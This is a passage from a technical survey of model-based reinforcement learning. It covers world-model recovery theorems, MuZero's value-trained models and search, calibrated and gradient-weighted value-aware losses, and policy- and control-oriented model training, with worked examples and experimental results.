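These results are not yet ready for practical use. They assume that Γ̄ is finite, which Arumugam and Van Roy leave to later work, and how to compute the simplification in a large environment is an open question. In their example, individually minor parts can also add up. With N = 1,000, no environment after the hundredth can yield a reward of even 0.01 per step, but together those 900 account for about 31% of the highest possible reward.

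### What success at many goals implies

The results so far start from a model and work out how well an agent can plan with it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from an agent that succeeds at many goals and proves that its policy must contain an accurate model of the environment, even if nobody trained the agent to have one.

The theorem assumes a finite environment that the agent fully observes, with fixed transition probabilities and at least two actions. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other. Instead of rewards, it receives goals. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then taking a certain action in another, or a choice between several such sequences. Its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent's policy is deterministic, and for every goal up to depth n,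 its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. Then, for n greater than 1, someone who knows only the policy can estimate every transition probability P with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof uses goals that the agent can meet in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's first action reveals which way it has chosen, and so which one is more likely to succeed. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that the vacuum can illustrate. Suppose the vacuum has to clean on a low battery ten times, and its first action commits it to running flat either exactly four times or exactly five times. If the true chance of running flat is 0.5 each time, an optimal agent chooses five. Offered five or six, it again chooses five. Those two choices are both optimal only if the chance lies between 5/11 and 6/11.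 More repetitions narrow this range, so deeper goals reveal the chance more precisely.

With δ = 0.1 and a true probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.24 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for depth 101. At depth 1,001, the bound is 0.07 even if the agent achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate. The proof needs only a small set of n goals, not every goal of that depth.

Rare events are an exception. With δ = 0.1, the bound at depth 101 for a transition with probability 0.01 is 0.015. This is larger than the probability, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and still treat the event as impossible. The bound rules this out only at depths above about 220.

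Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Agents trained on longer records of random actions learned to handle deeper goals, and the average error in the recovered probabilities fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, as the theorem would suggest. But at every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about these agents. The recovery worked anyway because their average regret was low. It's encouraging that the result doesn't depend on success at every goal, although this is only one small artificial environment.

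The length of the goals matters as well as their variety. The theorem gives no useful bound for agents that look only one step ahead, and Richens and colleagues prove that no better analysis could give one. An agent can choose optimally for every goal about the next state without its policy revealing anything definite about the transition probabilities.

The choice between L and R helps to explain this. Suppose a model gives L probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 of leading to x, y and z, and gives R probabilities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. It misplaces 20% of the probability for each action. But the difference between L's and R's probabilities is right for every state, so the agent chooses correctly whatever x, y and z are worth. In the original task, the model underestimates both actions' values by 2, so its error, like model C's shared error, can do harm only at an earlier decision.

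The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the recovered model, but not that the agent uses that model to plan. It applies only to agents that see their environment's full state and succeed at goals about individual states. A vacuum that cleans well but can't pursue goals about the carpet pattern doesn't meet the second condition, so its predictions about the carpet may be as bad as proper value equivalence would allow.

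### Certifying one transition at a time

Real agents are usually good at some things and bad at others. For an agent that shops online, success may depend on a single step, such as logging in, while mistakes about most other pages do no harm. Lu and colleagues argue in a June 2026 paper that a guarantee covering all goals is therefore the wrong thing to look for. They prove that, for any δ below 1, an agent that is not optimal misses the required success rate on some sufficiently deep goal. Their proof covers agents that choose actions using only the current state and the goal. Richens and colleagues also allow agents to use their history, and they fix the depth in advance, so the two results don't conflict.

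Lu and colleagues instead use goals whose best achievable success rate depends on only one transition probability. If the agent does well enough at a suitable set of these goals, with δ below 0.5, the error in that one probability is at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)}+\frac{\delta}{1-2\delta}\,P(1-P)$$

The agent can be hopeless at everything else. The table compares the two bounds for δ = 0.1:

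| Goal depth n | P = 0.5: Richens and colleagues | P = 0.5: Lu and colleagues | P = 0.01: Richens and colleagues | P = 0.01: Lu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.236 | 0.083 | 0.047 | 0.053 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.032 | 0.005 | 0.002 |

The new bound is much tighter for a common transition at moderate depth. But its second term doesn't shrink as goals get deeper, so the older bound eventually becomes tighter unless δ also falls.

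Using this as a safety check requires knowing the true transition probability, because the certification algorithm takes it as an input and checks whether it lies in the range implied by the agent's choices. A tester with a simulator can run this check, but in an unfamiliar environment nobody knows the true probability.

### Reusing a model for a different reward

These results suggest that a model that is good enough for one reward may fail with another in the same environment, as happened in Wang and colleagues' two-task gridworld. The three models of L and R show how irregular such failures can be:

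| Values of x, y, z | True values of L, R | Best action | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 9, 8 | L | L | **R** | L |
| 10, 0, 0 | 5, 4 | L | **R** | L | L |
| 0, 0, 10 | 1, 2 | R | R | **L** | R |
| 10, 0, 6 | 5.6, 5.2 | L | **R** | L | **R** |

Bold type marks the wrong choices. Every model fails on at least one task, and none is best on all of them. Model B, which maximum likelihood selects, is wrong on two of the four tasks.

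Model C leads to the right choice on the first three tasks, so a tester who tried only those might conclude that it was safe. But it leads to the wrong choice on the fourth, whose values are those of the second task plus 0.6 times those of the third. If model C had the right values for the second and third tasks, it would also have the right values for any such combination of them. Making the right decisions on both tasks doesn't guarantee the right decision on a combination. This is a good reason to train a model on values instead of decisions when the reward may change, even though a single decision can be right without correct values.

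*Decision-focused* training selects a model by the return its plans earn, as Joseph and colleagues did with the plate in the water channel. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) shows that several models can satisfy the decision-focused objective equally well for the training reward. Some of them may do badly when the reward changes, and the training reward gives no grounds for choosing between them.

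The proposed remedy uses this freedom by training on an objective that combines the return for the original reward with the average return over a range of rewards the agent may face later. The designer needs to know only the limits of the range, not how likely each reward is. The paper proves that this can do better than both maximum likelihood and ordinary decision-focused training, and reports good results with a synthetic simulator, a cancer simulator and hospital data on the treatment of low blood pressure.

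The method was designed for simple, interpretable models, which have little spare capacity. If the range of rewards is narrow, one model may do well on all of them. As the range widens, fewer models do, and a simple model class may contain none. Averaging then produces a compromise, and a good average can hide a poor result for one reward. If nobody knows what the future rewards will be, maximum likelihood has the advantage of not favouring any of them, but model B shows that it still isn't safe for all of them.

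## MuZero and models trained to predict values

An agent can't check its model against every policy and value function it might ever use, so a practical method has to use only the ones that come up in training. MuZero is the best-known agent that works this way. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained it on three board games and 57 Atari games. Its model predicts only rewards, values and the agent's own choice of action, and never has to reproduce a board or a screen.

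### Training without reproducing observations

MuZero's model has three neural networks. The *representation function* turns recent observations into a hidden state, a list of numbers with no fixed meaning. In Atari, this function's input is the last 32 screens and the last 32 actions. The *dynamics function* takes a hidden state and an action and returns a predicted reward and a new hidden state. The *prediction function* takes a hidden state and returns an estimate of its value and a probability for each action.

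Suppose a robot vacuum with a camera used this method and had a recording in which it cleaned twice and then docked. One round of training would go as follows:

1. Encode the observations at the start of the recording as a hidden state.
2. Apply the dynamics function three times, using the actions the vacuum actually took. The model sees none of the later images.
3. At each step, compare the predicted reward with the reward received, the predicted value with an estimate based on later rewards, and the predicted action probabilities with the result of a tree search that the vacuum ran at that moment.
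4. Adjust all three networks together to reduce the total error.

Apart from a small penalty on large network weights, the loss for a recording that starts at time t is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Big[\ell^{r}(u_{t+k},r^{k})+\ell^{v}(z_{t+k},v^{k})+\ell^{p}(\pi_{t+k},p^{k})\Big]$$

Here r<sup>k</sup>, v<sup>k</sup> and p<sup>k</sup> are the predicted reward, value and action probabilities after k imagined steps, and each ℓ measures the error in one of them. The targets are the observed reward u, the value estimate z and the search result π. In board games, z is the final result of the game. In Atari, it is the discounted sum of the next few rewards and the search's value estimate for the state that follows them. Schrittwieser and colleagues used K = 5.

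The carpet pattern in the vacuum's images affects none of these targets, so the hidden state can leave it out. The loss only requires the prediction function to produce the right outputs from an imagined hidden state, which doesn't have to match the one that the representation function would compute from the real image at that moment. Evers, Meo and colleagues (2026) point out in *EfficientTDMPC* that training the reward and value networks on imagined states teaches them to compensate for the dynamics function's errors. An error in the hidden state can therefore be harmless because these networks have learned to correct for it.

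Fitting several steps at once also matters. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a MuZero-like method for linear systems with quadratic costs, where rotating the hidden state can leave its predicted cost unchanged. Suppose the hidden state is a point in the plane and its cost is its squared distance from the origin. A model that predicts (4, 3) instead of (3, 4) gets the cost right, because both come to 25. But if the next action moves the point by (−1, 0), the true cost becomes 20, while the model predicts 18. Tian and colleagues therefore suggest training on predictions several steps ahead or realigning the hidden states. They also prove that their method finds a near-optimal controller from a single, sufficiently long recording.

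### Searching with the model

Before every move, MuZero runs a Monte Carlo tree search that starts from the current hidden state. Each simulation follows the highest-scoring actions down the tree until it reaches an action it hasn't tried. The dynamics function then predicts the reward and the next hidden state, and the prediction function supplies that state's value and action probabilities. Finally, the search uses these predictions to update the average value of every action along the path. The score of action a in hidden state s is

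$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the action's average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, N(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the action, and N(s) is the total for all actions in that state. P is the probability from the prediction function, usually called the *policy prior*, and c is about 1.25. After the last simulation, MuZero chooses a move at random, favouring the actions that the search tried most often. The share of visits each action received becomes the target π for training the policy prior.

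The prior strongly restricts the search. In Atari, MuZero runs 50 simulations per move, and an untried action with a prior of 1% never scores above 0.09, so the search does not try it unless every action it has tried looks nearly worthless. With the 800 simulations used in board games, the score of such an action can rise to 0.36.

In board games, some errors in MuZero's model can be harmless. MuZero is given the legal moves in the current position, but its search doesn't check whether later moves are legal. Schrittwieser and colleagues report that the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its games. The model's predictions about illegal moves could therefore be nonsense, but the search would hardly ever use them.

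In Go, MuZero slightly outperformed AlphaZero, an earlier DeepMind program that searched with the true rules. It performed about as well as AlphaZero when both searched for up to ten seconds per move, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, MuZero set new records for mean and median score, but longer searches helped much less than in Go, and the gains stopped at about 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari models were less accurate. By the end of training, the policy prior alone also played Atari well, so search had less to improve.

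### Predecessors and successors

MuZero's approach builds on two designs from 2017. The Predictron, also from DeepMind, learned an abstract model by predicting values but had no actions to choose between. *Value Prediction Network* added actions and a simple search, on the premise that planning requires only the rewards and values of future states. Its search did not use a policy prior.

Later systems mostly tried to learn from less data. EfficientZero did this in Atari by adding a second training signal that keeps imagined hidden states consistent with real ones, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). *EfficientZero V2* (2024) extended the method to continuous control and outperformed DreamerV3 by a large margin with 50,000 to 200,000 interactions. TD-MPC and its successor TD-MPC2 replace tree search with model-predictive control. They still train reward and value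 networks on imagined states, but they are only partly value-trained because the model also learns to predict the next latent state.

In 2026, this family is still among the strongest for simulated robot control. Evers and colleagues' agent, published in May, set a new record for learning from limited data on two standard groups of tasks, the DeepMind Control Suite and HumanoidBench. It needed 57% fewer steps to reach the final performance of the agent it builds on. Among other changes, it adds four dynamics networks and trains the value network on imagined states from all four. A newer relative, *Beyond Policy Alignment* (2026), had a higher average score than an earlier TD-MPC descendant on eight of thirteen HumanoidBench tasks, but its results varied widely between training runs. On one balancing task, it averaged 387 with a standard deviation of 255, while the earlier agent averaged 98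 with a standard deviation of 18.

### A family of value losses

Iterative VAML and MuZero look like quite different methods, one derived from theory and the other built for performance. Claas Voelcker and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, show that their value losses belong to one family:

$$\mathbb E\Big[\Big(\hat V(\hat x_m)-\Big[\sum_{i=0}^{b-1}\gamma^{i}r_{m+i}+\gamma^{b}V_{\text{tar}}(x_{m+b})\Big]\Big)^2\Big]$$

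The first term is the estimated value of x̂<sub>m</sub>, the state the model predicts after m steps. The target in square brackets consists of the b rewards that follow those m steps in the real recording, plus an estimate V<sub>tar</sub> of the value of the state reached after them. Training treats the target as fixed during each update.

| Method | Model steps m | Reward steps b | What the loss trains |
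|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value learning without a model | 0 | 1 or more | Values |
| Iterative VAML with one sample from the model | 1 or more | 0 | Model |
| TD-MPC | 1 or more | 1 | Model and values |
| MuZero | 1 or more | 1 or more | Model and values |

With b = 0, the target contains no observed rewards, so the loss can make the model agree with the current value estimates but can't improve them. With b of 1 or more, the loss can train both the model and the value estimates.

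### Why the sampled loss favours too little variance

MuZero, TD-MPC and most related agents use *deterministic* models, which always predict the same next state for a given state and action. A *stochastic* model can give different next states each time. Voelcker and colleagues found that the usual loss can select the wrong model if the model is stochastic.

Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, so its expected next value is 5. A perfect stochastic model would predict each state half the time. But training compares the value of one state sampled from the model with the value of one independently recorded outcome. These values agree half the time and differ by 10 the other half, so the average squared error is 50. A deterministic model that always predicts a state worth 5 is off by 5 every time, so its average squared error is 25. Minimising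 this loss therefore favours the deterministic model, even though both models have the right expected value.

The loss is the sum of three terms: the squared error in the expected value, the variance of the model's predicted values, and the variance of the real values. Only the first should count. The last is 25 for every model, so it doesn't affect the comparison, but the model's own variance does. This becomes a problem if no available state is worth exactly 5. Suppose the closest is worth 4:

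| Model's prediction | Expected value | Model's variance | Average loss | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 10, equally likely | 5 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 0 | 26 | 26 |

The uncorrected loss selects the model that always predicts 4, even with unlimited data and a perfect model available. If another action leads to a guaranteed 4.5, the agent will take that action and lose 0.5.

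Drawing more samples from the model helps, because averaging k of them divides the model's variance term by k. In this example, though, it would take more than 25 samples before the perfect model had the lower loss. Voelcker and colleagues instead estimate the variance term from the samples and subtract it:

$$\Big(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}V(\hat x_i)-V(x')\Big)^2-\frac1k\,\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}\big[V(\hat x)\big]$$

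where the x̂<sub>i</sub> are the model's samples, x′ is the real next state, and the last factor is the estimated variance of a single sample's value. Two samples are enough. In many problems involving squared errors, a similar correction is impractical because it needs two independent outcomes from the same real state. Here the unwanted variance comes from the model, which can generate as many samples as the agent wants.

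### Learning the wrong values with the right model

The correction doesn't solve a second problem, which arises when the same loss also trains the value function. In the example, let A be the state worth 0 and B the state worth 10, and suppose the model is perfect. When the model samples A, the real outcome is equally likely to be A or B, so training pushes the value of A towards 0 half the time and towards 10 the other half. The estimates for A and B both settle at 5. Their average is right, but an agent that could choose between A and B would have no reason to prefer B.

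Subtracting the model's variance fixes only the average. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the model with the corrected loss and the value function with ordinary value learning (m = 0). MuZero's loss already includes a term with no imagined steps, which should push the values of real states in the right direction.

A deterministic model avoids both problems. It has no variance of its own, and it represents the uncertain outcome as a single hidden state whose correct value is 5.

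### When one predicted state is enough

Voelcker and colleagues prove that a deterministic model can get one-step expected values exactly right even in a random environment. Suppose the next state is equally likely to be worth 0 or 10, so its expected value is 5. If values vary continuously across a connected set of states, some state must be worth exactly 5, and the model can predict that state. The proof also requires the set of states to be compact, the transition probabilities to change continuously with the state, and the encoder to be continuous and to give every state its own latent state.

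This supports the common practice of using deterministic models, but the theorem shows only that such a model exists and doesn't guarantee that training will find it. It also covers only one step and one value function. A state worth 5 may respond to later actions quite differently from either of the states that could really follow, so a deeper search from it could go wrong.

Voelcker and colleagues first tested the losses on randomly generated environments with 50 states, using 1,000 environments for each comparison. They limited the models' capacity and measured the error in the value estimates for a fixed policy. In nearly deterministic environments, the correction made no difference to models trained in the Iterative VAML style. As the environments became more random, the corrected loss gave the lowest value error, below that of maximum likelihood. The uncorrected MuZero-style loss did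 poorly even in deterministic environments, because the models' predictions were highly random at the start of training.

The results were less clear on seven harder tasks with a simulated humanoid and a simulated dog. The correction clearly helped humanoid agents trained with the MuZero-style loss. With the Iterative VAML-style loss, it made the models' predictions more varied but had little effect on performance. Too little variance in the model may therefore be a minor problem in practice, and Voelcker and colleagues suspect that errors in learning values do more damage. Iterative VAML with ordinary value learning did at least as well as the MuZero-style method. Deterministic models did best on the humanoid and stochastic ones on the dog, even though the simulator is deterministic. All these agents also used an auxiliary prediction loss, and they failed on the humanoid tasks without it.

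### How far MuZero's model can be trusted

A simplified version of MuZero's loss is an upper bound on the loss for proper value equivalence, so a model with zero loss for enough policies would support optimal planning. In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how close real models come to this. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout, all with deterministic dynamics. To isolate the model, they left out the value network and compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total that sequence earned.

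For an agent's own behaviour, the model's predictions were very accurate a few steps ahead but less accurate further ahead. When He and colleagues evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and of four in the other two, the model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. This held in all three environments. Models from early in training also made large errors when evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, except in Breakout, where the test covered only five steps. A model can't guide the agent to a better policy unless it predicts a higher value for that policy.

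He and colleagues next removed the policy prior, so that the search treated all actions as equally promising at first. With the true dynamics, the search could still find good actions. With the learned model, it failed completely in the spacecraft task and Breakout, and did much worse in the pole task than with the true dynamics. When the prior was restored, search with the learned model improved on the agent's unaided policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though far less than search with the true dynamics did. In Breakout, it still did not help.

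This test demanded more of the model than MuZero normally does. He and colleagues replaced the value network with random sequences of imagined actions, so planning depended on the model alone. In the spacecraft task, these simulations could run for 128 steps, although the model had trained on only ten. MuZero normally stops much earlier and uses its value network for the rest. The results may also not apply to agents with additional training signals, such as EfficientZero.

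In the pole task, He and colleagues found that the model's errors on the paths the search explored were smaller with the prior than without it. The prior learns from the agent's recent behaviour, for which the model is most accurate, so following the prior keeps the search where the model is reliable.

MuZero's model errors are harmless partly because its planner searches mainly the actions to which the policy prior assigns high probability. With a planner that searches more widely, the same errors could change decisions, even if the model and the task stayed the same. However, the narrower search may miss a much better plan that has low probability under the prior.

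Other planners also need limits of some kind. Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q, an agent that learns a similar model but normally acts without planning. The planner lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of 17 tasks but raised TD-MPC2's on 12, although the two models were about equally accurate. On the task of making a humanoid stand, planning lowered MR.Q's score by 757 points and raised TD-MPC2's by 234. Yet MR.Q's predictions of a plan's value were off by only 4 on average, compared with 41 for TD-MPC2.

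Chang and colleagues attribute the damage to overestimated values. The planner chooses actions that MR.Q's policy would not, so the value network has to estimate values for states and actions unlike those it was trained on. They made these estimates more conservative by using the lowest from ten value networks, both in training and when scoring plans. With this change, planning helped, and the agent had the best average score on three of four groups of tasks. The errors were in the value estimates at the end of each plan, which suggests that improving the model's transitions alone would not have been enough.

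An agent that searches again from old states to produce new training targets may never carry out the actions it finds, so real experience may never correct the errors that led to them. To address this, Evers and colleagues subtract a penalty from a plan's estimated return when their networks disagree about it. The penalty helped on tasks that can end early, such as those where a humanoid can fall over, but not on the others they tested. On a humanoid walking task, a moderate penalty worked best. Tripling it made the agent perform worse, though still better than with no penalty.

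## Why value-aware losses often failed in practice, and the alternatives

Models trained on values can work very well, as in MuZero and its relatives, but researchers who put value-aware losses into other kinds of agent were often disappointed. In *Decision-Aware Model Learning for Actor-Critic Methods*, Lovatto, Bueno and colleagues (2020) tried Iterative VAML's approach in actor-critic agents, which train a policy (the actor) and a value network (the critic) side by side. On continuous control tasks, agents whose models were trained by maximum likelihood often earned more reward and took less computation.

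Modhe, Kamath and colleagues (2021) had the same problem in *Model-Advantage and Value-Aware Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. When they swapped a value-aware loss into an existing agent and changed nothing else, it worked well only on three easy tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

A third negative result is more surprising, because the task should have favoured value-aware training. In *Learning Representations for Pixel-Based Control*, Tomar, Mishra and colleagues (2021) trained agents to control simulated bodies from camera images with driving videos playing in the background. Their standard agent compressed each image into a latent state and learned to predict the next latent state and the reward. The value-aware version instead learned to match the critic's value for the next latent state. The value-aware agent could have ignored the videos, but it did worse than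 the standard agent on average over six tasks, whether or not it also predicted rewards.

### What went wrong

A value network gives sensible values only for states like those it was trained on. Early in training, even those values are poor, and Tomar and colleagues suggest that the background videos made them noisier. Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an untrained model often predicts states far from the data, where the value network's output is arbitrary. Suppose the real next state is worth 6, and the value network also outputs 6 for a posture that the robot's body can't reach. A model that predicts the impossible posture then has zero loss. The next round of value training may change that output to 2, and the same prediction would then have a large loss.

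The value-aware loss also has too many minima, because it is zero at every state with the same value as the real next state. Squared prediction error is zero only at the real next state. For example, a pendulum leaning ten degrees to the left may have the same value as one leaning ten degrees to the right. If the model predicts the wrong side, small corrections increase the loss because they move the prediction toward upright, which has a higher value. Training can get stuck on the wrong side even after the value function has changed.

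Voelcker and colleagues saw both problems in a pendulum task. They saved value functions from successive stages of an agent's training and fitted models to them in turn. With a linear model, the value-aware loss worked well. A network with 16 hidden units matched the first value function but diverged rapidly once the value function changed, because it had learned to predict states the pendulum can't reach. Farahmand's guarantee for Iterative VAML doesn't cover this failure, since it assumes that training finds the best model in the class.

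Value-aware losses also provide less training signal. If a state consists of eleven numbers, squared error provides eleven targets for each transition, while a value-aware loss provides one. Near the real state, the prediction can therefore move in ten independent directions without changing the value much. In stochastic environments, the sampled version of the loss also favours models with too little variance.

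Modhe and colleagues emphasise stale value estimates. Their loss is meant to use the policy's value *in the current model*, which changes with every model update. But a Dyna-style agent usually updates its model many times before it next trains its policy and value network, so the value estimates go out of date. This may not explain Lovatto and colleagues' result, because their agents updated the model only once every few policy and critic updates.

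### Weighting errors by how much they change the value

Voelcker and colleagues' remedy, VaGraM, never evaluates the value function at a predicted state. Let e = ŝ − s′ be the difference between the predicted and the real next state, and let g be the gradient of V at the real one, so g<sub>j</sub> is how fast the value changes with the j-th number in the state. If the error is small, a first-order expansion gives

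$$V(\hat s)-V(s')\approx\sum_{j=1}^{d}g_j\,e_j$$

where d is the number of dimensions. Squaring the right-hand side gives an approximate value-aware loss that depends on the value function only at states in the data.

This loss still has too many solutions. If the gradient is (4, 1), an error of (1, −4) has no loss because the two effects cancel, and neither does an error of (100, −400), for which the expansion is meaningless. Voelcker and colleagues therefore minimise an upper bound in which nothing can cancel:

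$$\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{d}g_j\,e_j\Big)^2\le d\,\sum_{j=1}^{d}g_j^2\,e_j^2$$

The right-hand side is ordinary squared error with a weight for each dimension. With a gradient of (4, 1), an error in the first dimension counts 16 times as much as an equal error in the second. If no component of the gradient is zero, only predicting the real next state gives zero loss.

VaGraM penalises some harmless errors, because errors in different dimensions can no longer cancel. It could also miss a serious error where values change abruptly. If every position up to a cliff edge has a value of 10 and every position beyond it has a value of 0, the gradient is zero on both sides, but a small error that crosses the edge changes the value by 10. A neural network would smooth out the edge somewhat, so the weight on errors near it would not be exactly zero.

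Voelcker and colleagues tested VaGraM on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using a Dyna-style agent called MBPO. With the usual networks of four layers and 200 units per layer, VaGraM did no better than maximum likelihood. With two layers of 64 units, the agent couldn't keep the robot upright even briefly when its model was trained by maximum likelihood, but with VaGraM it earned almost as much reward as with the larger networks.

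Voelcker and colleagues also added irrelevant numbers to the state, with dynamics that are hard to predict. VaGraM and maximum likelihood both worked with five. With fifteen, VaGraM earned much more reward than maximum likelihood, but with twenty neither could balance the robot consistently. They attribute this failure to the value network, which couldn't tell relevant from irrelevant numbers with the data available. Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty when they tried to estimate relevance in their gridworld. A value-aware loss moves part of the problem from the model to the value function, which has to learn from the same limited experience.

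### Keeping the values up to date

Modhe and colleagues kept the value-aware loss but refitted the value network during model training, after every 5 or 20 model updates depending on the agent. The refitting uses only imagined experience, so it needs no extra data from the environment.

They also derived a new loss. Let V be the policy's value function in the model, and let δ<sub>t</sub> be the difference between the value of the state that really followed at time t and the value the model expected. If the rewards are known, the discounted sum of these differences gives the exact error in the policy's return:

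$$\Big|\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E[\delta_t]\Big|\le\sum_t\gamma^{t+1}\,\mathbb E\,|\delta_t|$$

The left-hand side is the quantity of interest, but it gives only one training signal per trajectory. Modhe and colleagues instead minimise the right-hand side, which gives one per transition. In an empty gridworld, agents learned faster with this loss than with one that minimises the left-hand side directly. Agents using maximum-likelihood models fell furthest behind as the grid grew to 16 by 16.

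Using absolute values instead of squares creates a problem in random environments, because the average absolute error is smallest at the median. In the choice between L and R, each action leads more than half the time to a state worth 10. A model that predicts 10 for both would therefore have the lowest loss, and the agent couldn't tell which action was better. The robot simulators in Modhe and colleagues' main tests are deterministic, so the problem doesn't arise there.

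The results depended heavily on the agent. With the SLBO agent, refitting the values improved performance on every task except two easy ones. The new loss beat plain maximum likelihood on most tasks and did about as well as SLBO's own loss, which adds a smoothness term to the likelihood. With MBPO, value-aware losses came close to maximum likelihood on five tasks but did very badly on two running tasks, one with a four-legged figure and the other with half-cheetah. Stale values were evidently a problem, but correcting them did not make value-aware training reliable.

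### Adding latent prediction

EfficientZero and TD-MPC2 avoid many of these difficulties because their models also learn to predict the next latent state. Each transition then supplies many targets, so a model can no longer satisfy the loss by predicting an impossible state that happens to have the right value. The value and reward losses also shape the latent space, so the model doesn't necessarily have to predict everything in the image.

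Reward prediction and latent prediction each make up for a weakness in the other. When Tomar and colleagues removed reward prediction from their standard agent, its latent states became nearly identical for every image. The critic still trained the encoder, but with videos in the background its signal was too noisy to prevent this collapse. When they removed latent prediction instead, performance fell only slightly on most tasks, and it fell most on the cart-and-pole task.

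A model trained only to predict rewards might also discard too much information. A running robot's reward may depend only on how its centre of mass moves, but choosing good actions requires knowing the angles and speeds of all its joints. Tomar and colleagues suggest this is why a linear reward predictor, which ties the latent state more tightly to the reward, did worse than a nonlinear one.

In the later experiments with calibrated value losses, agents trained without an auxiliary prediction loss also failed on the humanoid tasks. Values seem most useful for selecting which details a model should keep, while the model learns much of what it needs from prediction. This makes it hard to say how much of these agents' success comes from their value losses.

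### Matching the policy gradient

Some agents improve a policy directly instead of choosing the action with the highest value. They estimate the *policy gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to raise its return fastest. Abachi, Ghavamzadeh and Farahmand (2020), in *Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*, argue that for such an agent, the model only needs to get this gradient right. They train it to minimise

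$$\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\pi_\phi)-\nabla_\phi\hat J(\pi_\phi)\big\|$$

where φ stands for the policy's parameters, J is the policy's true return, and Ĵ is its return estimated with the help of the model. In their main version, the model generates the states the policy would visit, and a critic trained on real data supplies the action values. In another, the model supplies both.

The second version is easy to apply to the choice between L and R. Suppose the policy has one parameter φ and chooses L with probability p = 1/(1 + e<sup>−φ</sup>). The policy gradient is then

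$$p(1-p)\,\big[Q(L)-Q(R)\big]$$

With p = 0.5, the true gradient is 0.25. Models A and C both give 0.25, but model B gives −0.1, which would push the policy towards the wrong action. The loss therefore penalises only the model that leads to a bad decision. Model C's shared error would still distort the gradient at the earlier choice between continuing and stopping.

The signal fades as the policy becomes more certain. At p = 0.5, model B's gradient is off by 0.35, but if the policy chooses L 99% of the time, the same model is off by only 0.014. This is reasonable while the policy changes slowly, but it means the loss gives almost no weight to the model's predictions about rejected actions, so a planner that compared all the actions from scratch could still make the wrong choice.

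Abachi and colleagues prove that an accurate enough model gives an accurate gradient, which leads to a policy close to the best the agent can represent. They also show that when a model is fitted to one policy and the policy then changes, the model's error grows in proportion to the change in the policy's parameters. In a small environment with a finite number of states, their method outperformed conventional training when the model had limited capacity.

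### Training through the planner

Nikishin, Abachi and colleagues (2021), in *Control-Oriented Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Differentiation*, train the model directly to maximize the return the agent gets by planning with it. Joseph and colleagues had done this by planning again after each adjustment to the model. Nikishin and colleagues instead calculate how a small change to the model would change the plan, which lets them adjust millions of parameters at once.

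The return stays constant until the agent switches actions, so they first make the agent choose actions at random, with higher probabilities for those with higher predicted values. Suppose it chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its predicted value. With model B, it would choose L 40.1% of the time and get an average return of 8.40. Raising the model's value for L from 8.2 to 8.3 increases these to 42.6% and 8.43, so training can detect the improvement.

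Next they need to know how the action values depend on the model. Running value iteration and differentiating every step would take a lot of memory, but the final values satisfy an equation that gives the answer directly. Suppose the model has one state, which pays a reward r at every step, and γ = 0.9. The value satisfies V = r + 0.9V. If r rises slightly, both sides must rise equally, so

$$\frac{dV}{dr}=1+0.9\,\frac{dV}{dr},\qquad\text{and hence}\qquad\frac{dV}{dr}=\frac{1}{1-0.9}=10$$

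The same method, called *implicit differentiation*, works for a large network, but it requires multiplying by the inverse of a very large matrix instead of dividing by 1 − 0.9.

The version that Nikishin and colleagues tested with neural networks makes big approximations, so it is less direct than the original idea. It takes a few steps of value training instead of solving for the final values, and it replaces the inverse matrix with the identity matrix. In the one-state example, using the identity matrix would give a derivative of 1 instead of 10. They were surprised to find no benefit from using the inverse. They also replaced the return with an error in the action values, measured on real transitions, because training on the return needed more data.

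The method still worked in the cart-and-pole task, even when the model had a single hidden unit. In one run, such a model predicted a nearly constant cart velocity and unrealistic cart positions, but the agent earned the maximum return of 500. Models trained this way had larger prediction errors than an untrained model, but led to higher returns than models trained by maximum likelihood. They were also more robust to added noise dimensions. A value-equivalence loss with a fixed set of policies and value functions failed when there was any noise, which suggests that the choice of value functions matters a great deal.

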